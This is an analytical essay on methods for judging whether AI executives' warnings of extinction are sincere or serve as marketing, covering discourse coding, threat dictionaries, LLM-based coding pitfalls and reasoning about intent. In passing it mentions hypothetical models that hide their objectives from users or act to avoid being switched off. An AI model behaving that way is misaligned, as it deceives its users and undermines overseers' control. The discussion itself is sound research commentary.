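Counting codes instead of words avoids some of these problems, because a coder reads each sentence before labelling it. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) counts codes to make critical discourse analysis (CDA) more systematic. Pérez-Urbina uses "Techno-Supremacy Doctrine" to mean an excessive trust in technology as the way to solve complex social problems. The scores measure this trust rather than talk of catastrophe, but they also record how writers respond to concerns about AI.

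He began with 19 people: the heads and technology chiefs of leading AI companies (including the chip maker Nvidia), several venture capitalists, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. He searched for book chapters, opinion articles and blog posts of at least 750 words published since 2017, and found 32. He kept two texts by each of the seven people who had written the most and on the most separate dates. These were Altman, Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, and the investors Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja. He excluded Musk and Demis Hassabis because they had published nothing eligible.

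Pérez-Urbina labelled individual sentences with two sets of codes. Twelve codes describe core beliefs about technology, and each has an opposite for sentences that contradict it. Another ten describe responses to concerns. He gave some codes double weight because he considered them more central to the doctrine or more forceful.

| Component | Weight 2 | Weight 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Core beliefs (pro) | Technology drives progress, is always the answer, has near-magical power or will bring a utopia; other approaches matter little; a complex problem has one definition | Efficiency comes first; social issues are technical problems; solving the technical version gives the best outcome; narrow solutions are preferable; deployment should be fast and wide; technology is objective and superior |
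| Reinforcing responses (pro) | Offers a technical solution; dismisses the concern; minimises it | Mentions other people's criticism; justifies the harm; refutes the concern; deflects it; presents it as neutral or good |
| Contradictions of core beliefs (anti) | Opposites of the double-weight beliefs | Opposites of the other beliefs |
| Critical responses (anti) | Offers a solution that is not mainly technical | Acknowledges a risk |

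He converts the counts to rates per thousand words, multiplies them by their weights and adds them up into a pro score and an anti score. Two formulas combine these:

Adherence = pro − anti

Balance = the smaller of pro and anti / (pro + anti)

Adherence is positive for texts that favour the doctrine. Balance runs from 0 for a completely one-sided text to 0.5 for one that gives both sides equal weight.

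In Pérez-Urbina's worked example, a text of 2,000 words has six sentences that present technology as the driver of progress and four that put efficiency first, or 3 and 2 per thousand words. The codes have weights of 2 and 1 respectively, so the core-belief score is 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8. He supposes that reinforcing responses score 2, contradictions of core beliefs 1 and critical responses 4. The pro score is then 8 + 2 = 10 and the anti score 1 + 4 = 5. Adherence is 5 and balance is 5/15, or 0.33.

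If both core-belief codes had a weight of one and everything else stayed the same, the core-belief score would be 5 and the pro score 7. Adherence would drop from 5 to 2, and balance would rise to 5/12, or 0.42. The same text would then barely lean towards the doctrine. Pérez-Urbina describes the scores as heuristics for choosing passages to read closely, and the weights matter less for that purpose. Anyone who wants to rank executives by their scores should recalculate them with several sets of weights and report only the rankings that hold across all of them.

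The result also depends on whether each code counts for or against the doctrine. "Critics fear that AI could kill us" scores one point for it, while "AI could kill us" scores one point against. If the writer of the second statement then proposes technical alignment research, that adds two points for the doctrine, leaving a net score of one point in its favour. A refutation also counts in favour, even if it is wrong.

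### What the scores showed

The typical text moderately favoured the doctrine and was fairly one-sided, but scores varied widely. Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and both of Andreessen's texts scored as strongly in favour. Amodei's remarks on Anthropic's safety policy at the 2023 AI Safety Summit were the most strongly against. Suleyman's article on containing AI also leaned against, but was more balanced, and a book chapter co-written by Taneja scored as almost exactly neutral. Andreessen's manifesto alone is therefore a poor guide to what the other six think.

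Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text than in their earlier one. Pérez-Urbina warns that this may reflect a different audience or purpose instead of a change of mind. He made that more likely by preferring two different types of text by each author. For example, Pichai's score rose sharply between 2020 and 2025, but the first text was an opinion article on why Google thinks AI needs regulation and the second was a post about "a golden age of innovation".

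The evidence that enthusiasm surged after ChatGPT launched in late 2022 is also weaker than it looks. Pérez-Urbina points out that four of the five texts with the most quasi-religious faith in technology date from after the launch. But ten of the 14 texts in the corpus do too, so one would expect three or four of five texts chosen at random to be that recent.

In the best-known pattern Pérez-Urbina found, writers acknowledge a concern, then manage, justify or resolve it in technology's favour, often by proposing a technical solution. This happened in 13 of the 14 texts. The exception was Andreessen's manifesto, which acknowledged no concerns at all. Pérez-Urbina calls pairing an acknowledged risk with a technical fix "particularly insidious", because repetition makes technology seem the natural answer to the harm it does.

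The pattern is real, but it doesn't distinguish much between texts. The 13 include Amodei's 2023 remarks, the most critical text in the corpus, and texts that mention risk only in passing. Doctors who warn of a disease and then recommend a vaccine follow the same order. Counting how often each writer offers a technical solution and how often a law, an inspection or a halt would reveal more, and Pérez-Urbina's codes allow this. A comparison with academics would show whether executives do this unusually often, and a second coder would show whether someone else sees the same moves in the same sentences.

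### Dictionaries of threat words

Before language models became good enough to label sentences, researchers measuring alarm in thousands of texts usually used a dictionary, a fixed list of words for software to count. Choi, Shrestha and colleagues built one for threats in *When danger strikes* (2022). They used algorithms to find words that commonly occur near talk of threats on Twitter, Wikipedia and other websites, and kept 240 of them. The list includes "attack", "crisis", "fear", "toxic" and "unstable", according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Threatening Language Can Be Contagious. This New Tool Tracks Its Spread* (2022).

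Choi and colleagues tested the dictionary by comparing threat language in a century of American newspapers with records of wars, natural disasters and epidemics. In periods with more threat language, presidents had higher approval ratings, share prices were lower and inventors filed fewer patents. Adding one threat word to a tweet about Covid-19 raised the expected number of retweets by 18 per cent. Michele Gelfand, who led the work, suggested that researchers could also apply the dictionary to speeches by chief executives.

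Analysts would have to be careful when applying a risk dictionary to AI companies' writing. In technical posts, "toxic" often describes offensive model output, an "attack" may be a researcher's attempt to trick a model, and "unstable" can describe a training run that goes wrong. A routine post about content filters could therefore score higher than the 22-word extinction statement. A word list would also score "AI will cause a crisis" and "AI will not cause a crisis" the same. These problems remain even if the dictionary works well on newspapers, so the analyst should read a random sample of the passages it flags and another of those it doesn't.

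A dictionary score also means little without a benchmark. *At war or saving lives?* used a list of security words to look for securitization in UK and US texts about Covid-19. The average score was 1.75 for the UK and 0.99 for the US. Earlier studies with the same list had found scores of about 5 for EU directives on security and 1.26 for a very large random corpus, so the British texts scored only a little above ordinary language and the American ones scored below it. Without these benchmarks, the gap between the two countries would suggest that British speakers treated the pandemic much more as a security matter.

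### Language models as coders

A language model can take account of negation and context, and researchers have already used models to code company filings and policies, with good agreement between model and human. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested whether studies that rely on labels from models reach the right conclusions. They had 18 models repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science, producing 13 million labels. They then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, for example that Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared the results with those from human labels.

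Even the best models that Baumann and colleagues tested led to a wrong conclusion for about 31 per cent of hypotheses, most often by missing a real difference. The rate ranged from 5 per cent for detecting humour to over 65 per cent for some attempts to classify ideology and frames, the tasks closest to coding developers' warnings. Models released after 2025 probably make fewer mistakes, but the researchers found that even highly accurate models could lead to wrong conclusions.

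In an invented example, a model codes 1,000 passages by developers and 1,000 by academics for urgency, and 100 in each group are urgent. The model finds 90 of the urgent passages in each group. It also wrongly marks 10 per cent of the developers' other passages as urgent, perhaps because it associates their names with alarm, but only 5 per cent of the academics'. It therefore labels 180 passages by developers and 135 by academics as urgent. This difference is statistically significant but comes entirely from the model's errors, even though it labelled 92 per cent of the passages correctly.

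Having the model label more passages won't help, because it will keep making the same error. This is why, in the study, 100 human labels alone kept false positives to around 10 per cent, while uncorrected mixtures of human and model labels had rates of 30 to 40 per cent. Statistical corrections can use the human labels to estimate and remove the model's bias, but they raised the rate at which researchers missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points. For a study of developers, people should label a random sample from each group of speakers, and the model should not see who is speaking.

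Researchers can also abuse the method. By choosing among the models and a few paraphrases of the prompt, Baumann and colleagues could produce a significant result for 94.4 per cent of hypotheses where no effect existed, and could reverse the direction of a real effect 68.3 per cent of the time. Readers of the finished paper would see nothing wrong. To guard against this, researchers can register the model and prompt in advance and report every combination they try.

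All this treats the human labels as correct, a big assumption when people disagree about what counts as urgent. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), experts instead check codes from humans and models without knowing which is which.

Cristiano and Giovannetti (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Support Critical Discourse Analysis?*, tested models on CDA. Three people with experience of CDA answered eight questions about each of 30 opinion articles on the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. GPT-4o and Llama-4 Maverick, both since overtaken by newer models, each answered the same questions five times. Each model's answers were much more consistent across its five runs than the people's answers were with one another. This doesn't show that the models were accurate, since a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

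GPT-4o matched the human majority for 97 per cent of articles on the function of the headline but only 67 per cent on the number of euphemisms, where Llama-4 matched it for 50 per cent. The models sometimes labelled quite explicit words as euphemisms. The human annotators also often disagreed about euphemisms, so some of the models' apparent errors may reflect unreliable human labels. The models also tended to attribute dehumanising expressions to the article itself until Cristiano and Giovannetti instructed them to consider the writer's own opinion. A model that codes Amodei's essays would need a similar instruction for passages where he describes views he rejects.

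### The "ideological detective"

A prompt can also determine the result before the model reads the text. In October 2025 Amodei published a statement defending Anthropic's policies and its commitment to American leadership in AI. Six days later, the website Discourse Depot had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro analyse it. The analysis, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), has the same title as the statement. In its prompt, the website told the model to act as an "ideological detective" and unmask the power relations in the text.

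On the page *Critical Discourse Analysis*, the site's author calls this prompt "overtly interventionist". It requires the model to name who benefits and to write a counter-discourse. Its stated aim is to expose how a text "manufactures consent", for example by hiding who is responsible or passing off an ideology as common sense. The author calls the project an experiment, and a warning on the site says the analyses don't guarantee accuracy or reveal what a writer intended.

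Gemini found what the prompt described. Amodei wrote that "AI should be a force for human progress, not peril", which Gemini criticized as hiding the company behind an abstraction. Although his sentence "We therefore supported a carefully designed bill in California" names the company as the actor, Gemini labeled the agency "explicit but minimized" and classified the sentence as evading accountability. He also cited a conservative think tank's finding that Claude was less politically biased, and Gemini described his choice of source as strategic. It labeled "there has been a recent uptick in inaccurate claims" an implied passive, although the sentence isn't passive.

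Some of these readings may be right, but almost any sentence Amodei could have written would fail under this prompt, so a finding against him carries little information. A fairer prompt would let the model answer that a sentence hides nothing, and would ask for evidence on both sides. The analyst could also run the original prompt on a control text, such as a statement by Anthropic's critics or a notice about library opening hours. If Gemini also found manufactured consent in the library notice, its verdict on Amodei would probably reflect the prompt more than his writing.

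## What a text can show about intent

The website that published Gemini's analysis of Amodei warned readers that such analyses can't reveal what a writer intended. The same warning applies to human analysts, who can easily go from describing how a text reads to claiming to know why someone wrote it.

Intent is what a speaker meant to achieve, function is what a text is suited to achieve, and effect is what it did achieve. The historian Quentin Skinner, in *Interpretation and the understanding of speech acts*, gives the example of a policeman who tells a skater on a pond that part of the ice is very thin. He may intend this as a warning, and the effect may be to frighten the skater or merely to irritate him. The remark would also function well as a way to clear the pond for the policeman's own children, but it doesn't follow that he had them in mind.

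A person can give a genuine warning out of kindness, self-interest or both. Much of the argument about AI developers concerns these motives, which are harder to establish than whether someone meant to warn.

### From a sentence in a prospectus to a motive

In October 2026 Anthropic told potential investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. An analyst might reason about that sentence as follows:

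1. The sentence makes Anthropic's technology seem powerful.
2. The warning therefore works as an advertisement.
3. Anthropic uses the warning as an advertisement.
4. Anthropic warns of extinction in order to sell shares.

The second statement describes function and the fourth describes intent, but the analyst found no new evidence in between. The third statement makes this shift easy to miss, because "uses" can describe either a plan or a lucky side effect. Words such as "deploys", "seeks to" and "strategically" have the same effect.

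The sentence suits several other purposes just as well. It might put off cautious investors, protect Anthropic from shareholders who later complain that they weren't warned, or state what the founders believe. The law also requires a prospectus, like a 10-K, to disclose risks to investors, as Ortutay (2026) explains in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. After Evan Hubinger's public estimate in September, Anthropic's lawyers would have had trouble defending a prospectus that left out the risk of extinction.

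The purpose of a risk factor is to tell investors what could happen to their money, so someone unfamiliar with this genre could also make the opposite mistake and find Anthropic callous. Ortutay quotes a passage in which Anthropic says that its models may develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, which "could adversely affect our business". To such a reader, this could sound as if the company cares about safety mainly because of revenue.

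### Whose intent, and for which readers?

Anthropic may not have had a single intention, because the people who worked on its filing may have had different ones. The filing's risk section is about 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to a chart in Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. No one writes a section that long alone. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) names the law firm Wilson Sonsini as working on Anthropic's listing, and Cooley and Wachtell on OpenAI's. A lawyer might have added the words about humanity to limit liability, an executive might have kept them because they are true, and a colleague might have been pleased that they make Claude sound formidable.

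The wording was already in a draft by late September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). It was still in the public filing four weeks later, but an outsider can't tell whether anyone tried to remove it. Sometimes the law supplies the wording almost directly, and then there is no point in analysing its tone. When Anthropic (2026) announced in June that it had submitted a confidential draft, for example, it cited Rule 135 of the Securities Act and added that the announcement was not an offer to sell securities.

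The prospectus also contains a letter from the founders, who write that "To build AI is to harness cognition itself". They presumably had more freedom there than the lawyers had in the risk section, so the letter is better evidence of how the founders want investors to see them. An analyst should code the two parts separately.

Different readers will also take different things from the same words. In *Discourse and Racism*, Wodak and Reisigl (2015) use "calculated ambivalence" to describe text that several groups can each read in their own way. Their example is a 2010 election poster on which the Austrian Freedom Party called for more courage for "Viennese blood". The phrase can refer to ancestry, but it is also the title of a waltz and an operetta by Johann Strauss. Wodak and Reisigl have good reason to call this calculated, but it comes from the party's decades of campaigning against foreigners,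 not from the poster. Investors, regulators, employees and journalists will also read Anthropic's prospectus differently, but that would be true of any public document about a serious danger, so it isn't a sign of calculation.

The word "strategy" can mislead readers in a similar way. In the discourse-historical approach, it means a "more or less accurate and more or less intentional plan of practices" for achieving an aim. Researchers can therefore describe habits of naming or softening without proving that anyone planned them. But most readers assume that a strategy is planned. A study that finds "intensifying strategies" in a developer's essays, in the technical sense, does not support a headline saying that the developer deliberately uses fear.

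### Expressing a belief and holding one

The philosopher John Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, separates what speakers express from what is in their minds. Most speech acts express a psychological state, which Searle calls the act's sincerity condition. An assertion expresses a belief, a promise an intention, and a request a desire. This holds even when the speaker is insincere, so a liar expresses a belief that he doesn't have. An analyst can therefore write that Anthropic *expressed* the belief that AI could threaten humanity without claiming that anyone there holds it.

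A hedged assertion makes the sincerity condition very easy to meet. Searle allows the degree of belief to "approach or even reach zero", as when someone puts forward a hypothesis. A lawyer who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a million can sincerely write that AI "could" pose existential risks. Anyone who accuses a developer of insincerity needs to challenge a stronger statement, such as Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent.

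Searle's scheme also shows that a speaker can be insincere in different ways. An executive who asks for a licensing law may want the law but not believe in the danger he gives as the reason. Another may fear the danger but hope that the law he publicly supports never passes. A critic would need different evidence to show that the warning was insincere than to show that the request was.

Skinner is more optimistic about recovering intentions. He recommends working out what an author was doing by placing the text in the argument it contributed to. When Machiavelli wrote that mercenary armies undermine liberty, he may have been repeating a commonplace, reluctantly conceding a point or attacking a general belief, depending on what his contemporaries were writing. By October 2026 AI developers had been talking about extinction for years, so Anthropic was repeating a familiar position in its prospectus,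 and leaving it out would have been more surprising than including it.

The philosopher Martin Hollis objected that this method shows only that an intention fits the text, not that the author had it. Skinner has two replies. One is to make claims only about texts, so that an analyst calls an essay an attack on some position without claiming that its author intended one. The other is to test the claim about the author by asking whether he held the beliefs the intention requires, whether he had a motive, and whether his other positions are consistent with it.

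Skinner compares the test of motive to detective stories, where it works well because most of the characters have no reason to kill the victim. It works badly for AI executives, who could warn people out of fear or to help sell shares. Testing for consistency is more promising, since a frightened executive and a calculating one should behave differently once warning people goes against their interests. Skinner accepts that even the most confident conclusions about intention are inferences, "defeasible at any time".

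The Times Higher Education review *How do we find out what he meant?* calls the method circular, because the conventions that are supposed to reveal an author's intention also need interpreting. This is a serious problem for Anthropic's prospectus. Mills calls its risk factors the wildest in the history of share offerings, so readers have hardly any earlier examples to help them judge whether "existential risks to humanity" is boilerplate, candour or a boast.

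The well-known argument against judging literature by its author's intention doesn't rule out asking what a developer meant by a warning. *The Intentional Fallacy* (Wimsatt and Beardsley, 1946) argues that an author's intention is "neither available nor desirable" as a standard for judging a literary work. But the essay is about poetry, and it makes an exception for "practical messages", which succeed only if the audience correctly infers the intention. The exception applies here because a warning is a practical message.

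Wimsatt and Beardsley also distinguished evidence in the text from external evidence, such as letters and reported conversations, and showed how external evidence can distort a reading. A critic who knew that John Donne was interested in the new astronomy took his line about the "moving of th'earth" to refer to the earth's orbit. They replied that an earthquake fits better, because Donne says the movement brings "harmes and feares", whereas the orbit is smooth. Readers who know that Anthropic was about to sell shares can just as easily read the sale into whatever the company wrote.

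### Habermas's tests applied to the extinction argument

In *Talking existential risk into being*, Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen (2024) did try to assess sincerity. They examined what they call the existential threat argument, that AI surpassing human intelligence is possible, if not inevitable, and could lead to human extinction if uncontrolled. Their framework comes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who distinguished communicative action, which aims at mutual understanding, from strategic action, which influences people by means other than a better argument, such as a hidden agenda. Someone aiming at mutual understanding implicitly claims that their statement is true, that they mean it (truthfulness) and that it is legitimate under shared norms (rightness).

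Westerstrand and colleagues find that the argument fails all three tests. On truth, they reject the premise that anyone can build an intelligence greater than ours. They say this premise wrongly reduces the mind to matter, and that language models calculate which words go together without understanding them. On rightness, they object that the argument depends on Western ideas of individual freedom and on longtermism, which gives priority to the far future. They think it neglects people AI already harms, especially in poorer countries.

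A full assessment of truthfulness would require knowing what speakers intend, so the paper is limited to examples from public statements and what one can infer from them. Sam Altman warned about artificial general intelligence while running a company whose mission is to build it. Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause while apparently investing in an AI company of his own. OpenAI publicly supported regulation but lobbied to weaken parts of the EU's AI law. Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, presented the 2023 extinction statement to the United Nations as an "expert consensus" while his government hoped to make Britain an AI superpower. The paper concludes that there is a "strong indication" that truthfulness is often lacking.

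Westerstrand and colleagues reach that conclusion partly by judging the argument false and then asking whether its proponents can sincerely believe it. But people often sincerely believe false things, so a false statement suggests insincerity only if the speaker probably knew better. Westerstrand and colleagues reject a view of the mind held by philosophers, neuroscientists and AI researchers whom they cite, most of whom presumably have no AI company to promote. If that view is mistaken, the mistake is common among experts, which makes it more likely that Altman made it honestly.

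Their framework makes it easier to mistake a failed test for evidence of intent. They write that one can reject a speech act as strategic if it fails any of the three tests. By that rule, an honest error counts as strategic, and calling it "strategic" then sounds like a finding about the speaker's motives.

They also rely on financial interest, which matters in a more limited way. An executive who profits from a warning has a reason to give it whether or not he believes it. His warning is therefore weaker evidence of belief than the same warning from someone with nothing to gain, but it is not evidence that he disbelieves it. The lobbying is their best example because it lets us compare what OpenAI said in public with what it did less publicly. But it is evidence about whether OpenAI wanted strict rules, not about whether Altman feared extinction. The British government's ambitions are irrelevant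 to both questions.

Westerstrand and colleagues concede that some proponents may genuinely believe the argument, and that without access to the proponents' motives "only limited conclusions can be drawn". Yet they go further in their conclusion, writing that the failed tests indicate the "untruthfulness of the proponents" and that one can't easily know which of them speak from ignorance and which are playing strategic games. This leaves out anyone who is sincere and well informed but disagrees with Westerstrand and colleagues about the mind.

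### How much a warning at a product launch proves

Probabilities help to show how far a single warning should change anyone's mind. Suppose that a developer launches a model and warns of catastrophe on the same day, and consider two explanations: the speaker is acting strategically and doesn't believe the warning, or the speaker is sincere and has no commercial motive. The rule for updating is:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the warning under strategy / probability under sincerity)

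The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strategic speaker would give such a warning at 50 per cent of launches and a sincere speaker at 30 per cent. The ratio is 0.5/0.3, so someone who began with even odds should now favour strategy by 5 to 3, a probability of about 63 per cent. The warning is some evidence of strategy, but not enough to accuse anyone of lying. If both kinds of speaker would give the warning equally often, the ratio is 1 and the warning doesn't change the odds, however cynical it sounds.

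Readers who start far apart will stay far apart, even when they reason correctly. A reader who began at 4 to 1 in favour of sincerity still thinks sincerity more likely after the warning, by 12 to 5. One who began at 4 to 1 in favour of strategy moves to 20 to 3 in favour of strategy.

The tenth warning adds very little evidence to the first, because a company that has decided to mention catastrophe at launches will keep doing so whatever its reason was. Multiplying the ratio for every new launch would give odds of about 165 to 1 for strategy after ten warnings, but that wrongly treats the warnings as independent.

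The calculation changes more when it includes speakers who both believe the warning and expect to profit from it. Suppose all three explanations are equally likely beforehand, and speakers with both motives warn at 70 per cent of launches.

| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of a warning | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy only | 33% | 0.5 | 33% |
| Sincerity only | 33% | 0.3 | 20% |
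| Both | 33% | 0.7 | 47% |

The probability that a commercial motive is present rises from 67 to 80 per cent, while the probability that the speaker believes the warning stays at 67 per cent. The second result depends on the inputs (with 0.6 instead of 0.7 it would fall to 64 per cent), but the example shows that evidence of a commercial motive can leave the probability of belief unchanged. With only two explanations, any increase in the probability of a commercial motive had to lower the probability of belief.

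A real case is harder because nobody knows the probabilities. In June 2026, days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic suggested in a blog post that the world might benefit from slower AI development. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing". The timing looks suspicious, but the suggestion may even be evidence of sincerity if a purely strategic company would be unlikely to propose slowing its business just before selling shares in it. A critic could reply that the suggestion carried little risk because it depended on global competitors agreeing. Both arguments are about the likelihood ratio, and the text of the blog post can't settle them.

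### Evidence from outside the text

Better evidence is much more likely under one explanation than under the other. Private messages are the obvious example. Suppose a lawsuit would uncover an email admitting "we don't believe this, but it sells" 20 per cent of the time if the warnings were purely strategic, and 0.1 per cent of the time if they were sincere. Finding one would multiply the odds that the warnings were strategic by 200. Finding none would multiply those odds by only about 0.8, since most people who issue strategic warnings are careful about what they put in writing.

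Drafts and internal comments would show who put a warning into a document, who objected and what reasons they gave. This could clear up some of the confusion that arises when several people write a company's document. For example, a lawyer's note that reads "add this in case we get sued" would explain why a sentence was included more clearly than close reading could.

Statements that a speaker made before having a company to promote are also useful, because the commercial motive was weaker or absent. They show what the person believed at the time, but people can change their minds, and a founder may have hoped to start a company long before doing so.

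A company's sacrifices can help distinguish fear from salesmanship if the loss is real and the benefit to the company is small. Giving up revenue, delaying a profitable model or supporting a law that would hurt the company more than its competitors is easier to explain by fear than by salesmanship. The analyst has to check what the company got in return, because a delay that raises the share price is little sacrifice. Refusing to make such a sacrifice is weaker evidence that a developer isn't afraid, since the developer may think that stopping alone would only hand the lead to somebody worse.

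Finally, analysts could compare what the same person tells audiences that give them different incentives. Someone who warns only when it helps sales should stop when speaking to customers the warning would scare away, whereas someone who warns out of fear should still warn them, or at least repeat the warning in private. Analysts should write down which pattern would support which explanation before looking at the statements.

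## Testing whether the warnings are a sales pitch

Critics say that warnings of extinction attract money, win developers favourable rules or distract people from present harms. Each of these alleged aims needs its own test, though critics often group them together as marketing. A company that wants investors to think its models are extremely powerful may want legislators to think they are less so. And proof that Sam Altman feared AI in 2015 wouldn't explain why he asked for a licensing law in 2023.

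### What the developers might be selling

Serazio makes a strong case that warnings attract money. AI is extremely expensive and its business model is still speculative, so its backers are betting on the future. Companies with record valuations need to be selling exceptionally powerful technology, and nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end the human species. The idea predates the share offerings of 2026. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* quotes Brian Merchant, who wrote in the LA Times that a company selling fearsome power needn't worry about scaring off customers.

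Selling a product by warning that it is dangerous would be mad in most industries. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport imagines Ford publishing a glossy report that its F-150 pickup trucks may soon burst into flames, and adding that it can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist. Merchant's argument survives this comparison only where the same ability makes a product both dangerous and useful. Catching fire doesn't make a truck more useful, but a model that could outwit a security team could probably also do a lot of office work. Customers gain nothing, however, from a model that hides its objectives from them, so a warning about that is a poor advertisement.

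People who say that developers want favourable rules may mean strict rules that small competitors can't afford to follow, or mild, voluntary or distant rules that leave developers alone for now. A strict bill should please developers who want the first kind and alarm those who want the second.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI executives talk about future catastrophes to make discrimination and deepfakes look small by comparison, and to make AI's developers seem the only people able to control it. He wrote the article for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making. He contrasts this tactic with that of American cigarette executives, who decided in December 1953 to answer the evidence about smoking by asking for more research, an approach other industries copied. He thinks the AI warnings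 diverted European politicians in early 2023, when they were negotiating the AI Act, which threatened the companies' profits. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, similarly complains that the warnings distract from the harms of data centres and AI weapons.

Kayser-Bril's history can also support the opposite conclusion. He notes that even the nuclear industry always minimised the risk of catastrophe. If makers of dangerous products nearly always deny the danger, they presumably think that admitting it would lose them money, so it would be a strange way to make a profit. His evidence of duplicity is also thin. He writes that none of the executives who signed the March 2023 letter calling for a moratorium abided by it, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic didn't sign the letter. He adds that Elon Musk once promoted the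 hyperloop, a transport system that exists only in theory, to derail a high-speed railway in California. If so, that is a reason to distrust Musk in particular. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives agreed on a plan in secret. He thinks it more likely that they saw how well the story worked and kept telling it.

Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the term criti-hype for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". His essay *You're Doing It Wrong* was aimed at people who criticise technology. Richard Seymour applies the term to AI companies in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He thinks their warnings depend on switching between two meanings of "goal". Researchers may say that a model has a goal when they mean only that its output follows a regular pattern. The extinction story then treats this goal as a real cause that can produce further goals, such as avoiding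 being switched off.

Seymour doesn't doubt that Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger speak in good faith. In his account, they believe that conscientious people must build AI before worse people do, so they see the risk as a reason to do the work. The charge of criti-hype therefore concerns the warnings' content and how they serve the industry, and evidence of sincerity can't refute it. Refuting it requires showing that the claims about AI's power aren't inflated.

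### The case for sincerity

In *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* (Obsolete, December 2024), the journalist Garrison Lovely defends the developers' sincerity, though not their conduct. He argues that the founders of the leading companies had long thought AI would matter enormously, for good or ill. As their companies grew, investors, lawyers and regulators gave them reasons to talk less about the danger. An employee at one of the companies, who had discussed the concern privately with "basically everyone relevant", told him it is usually genuine. Lovely doesn't name this person, who may have wanted to defend colleagues. But Coxon gave much the same account under his own name, while attacking two former employers.

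An executive can also be indifferent to whether a warning is true, rather than sincere or lying. According to an article in Tech Policy Press, people who hype technology are indifferent in this way, and many investors urge founders to present the most ambitious vision they can. Indifferent executives would talk about extinction when it helped their company and stop when it didn't, as liars would, so conduct can help identify a believer but can't distinguish indifference from lying.

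The explanations predict different things:

| | Attracting money | Favourable rules | Distraction | Sincere fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who warns | Companies that depend most on investors' faith in AI | Companies that strict rules would help, or that expect only mild ones | Companies under attack for present harms | People who feared AI before they had a stake in it |
| When | Near launches and fundraising, and less once fear puts buyers off | While legislators are drafting rules | While present harms are in the news | As evidence of danger grows, and in private too |
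| Conduct | No restraint that costs money | Support for strict rules that hurt rivals, or resistance to strict rules in general | Resistance to rules on present harms, but a welcome for rules on distant ones | Some costly restraint, and support for rules that bind the speaker's own company |

A frightened person can also want money, so evidence for the last column doesn't rule out the others.

### Most technology companies play the danger down

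People who argue about the warnings seldom look at the executives who don't give any. In late 2024, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, and Lovely collected their leaders' statements in Obsolete's *A Compilation of Tech Executives' Statements on AI Existential Risk*. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the fear of an AI overlord overhyped. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, chose "more hysterical". Jensen Huang compared AI to a microwave oven, although his company, Nvidia, makes most of the chips used to train large models and its market value had grown from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in two years. Musk was the only current head of a large technology firm who explicitly called AI an existential risk.

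The record isn't completely uniform. Sundar Pichai of Google said in 2023 that humanity might at some point lose control of the technology, and Nadella told an interviewer that year that runaway AI, if it happened, would be "a real problem". But Lovely makes a good argument that if fear served the whole industry, these men should have been spreading it. That they mostly haven't is strong evidence against the idea that Big Tech as a whole invented the danger. Lovely notes that the politicians Ted Cruz and JD Vance have taken up variants of this idea.

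A critic can reply that specialised AI companies gain more from warnings, since Microsoft has other things to sell, while OpenAI and Anthropic need investors to believe that AI will transform everything. One of Lovely's readers gave an example of how interests differ even among allies. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, argued for exempting open-source AI from regulation, while OpenAI, which Microsoft backed, argued that the most powerful models shouldn't be open. Huang's case weakens the critic's reply, though, because hardly anyone has profited more from faith in AI.

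In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared how often companies and their leaders spoke about extreme risks, which allows a rough test:

| Company | The company's own communications | Its leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Regularly | Regularly |
| OpenAI | Sometimes | Sometimes, with Altman growing more optimistic |
| Google DeepMind | Rarely | DeepMind's leaders regularly, Google's not |
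| xAI | No public information on extreme risks | Musk often |
| Meta | Rarely | Rarely, and often to dismiss them |
| DeepSeek | Not until late 2025 | The chief executive rarely speaks in public |
| Z.ai | Rarely | The chief executive signed a call to prohibit superintelligence |
| Alibaba | Rarely | Rarely |

Specialised companies do warn somewhat more, but there are exceptions. At xAI, the warnings come from Musk rather than the company, and the leaders of Google DeepMind warn although Google earns most of its money elsewhere. The Chinese companies are a poor test because the Chinese government told DeepSeek not to speak to the media without approval. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and its ratings of "regularly" and "rarely" are judgements rather than counts. At most, the table slightly favours the claim that specialised companies warn in order to attract money. It is equally consistent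 with sincere fear, because people who had long worried about AI founded several of the specialised companies.

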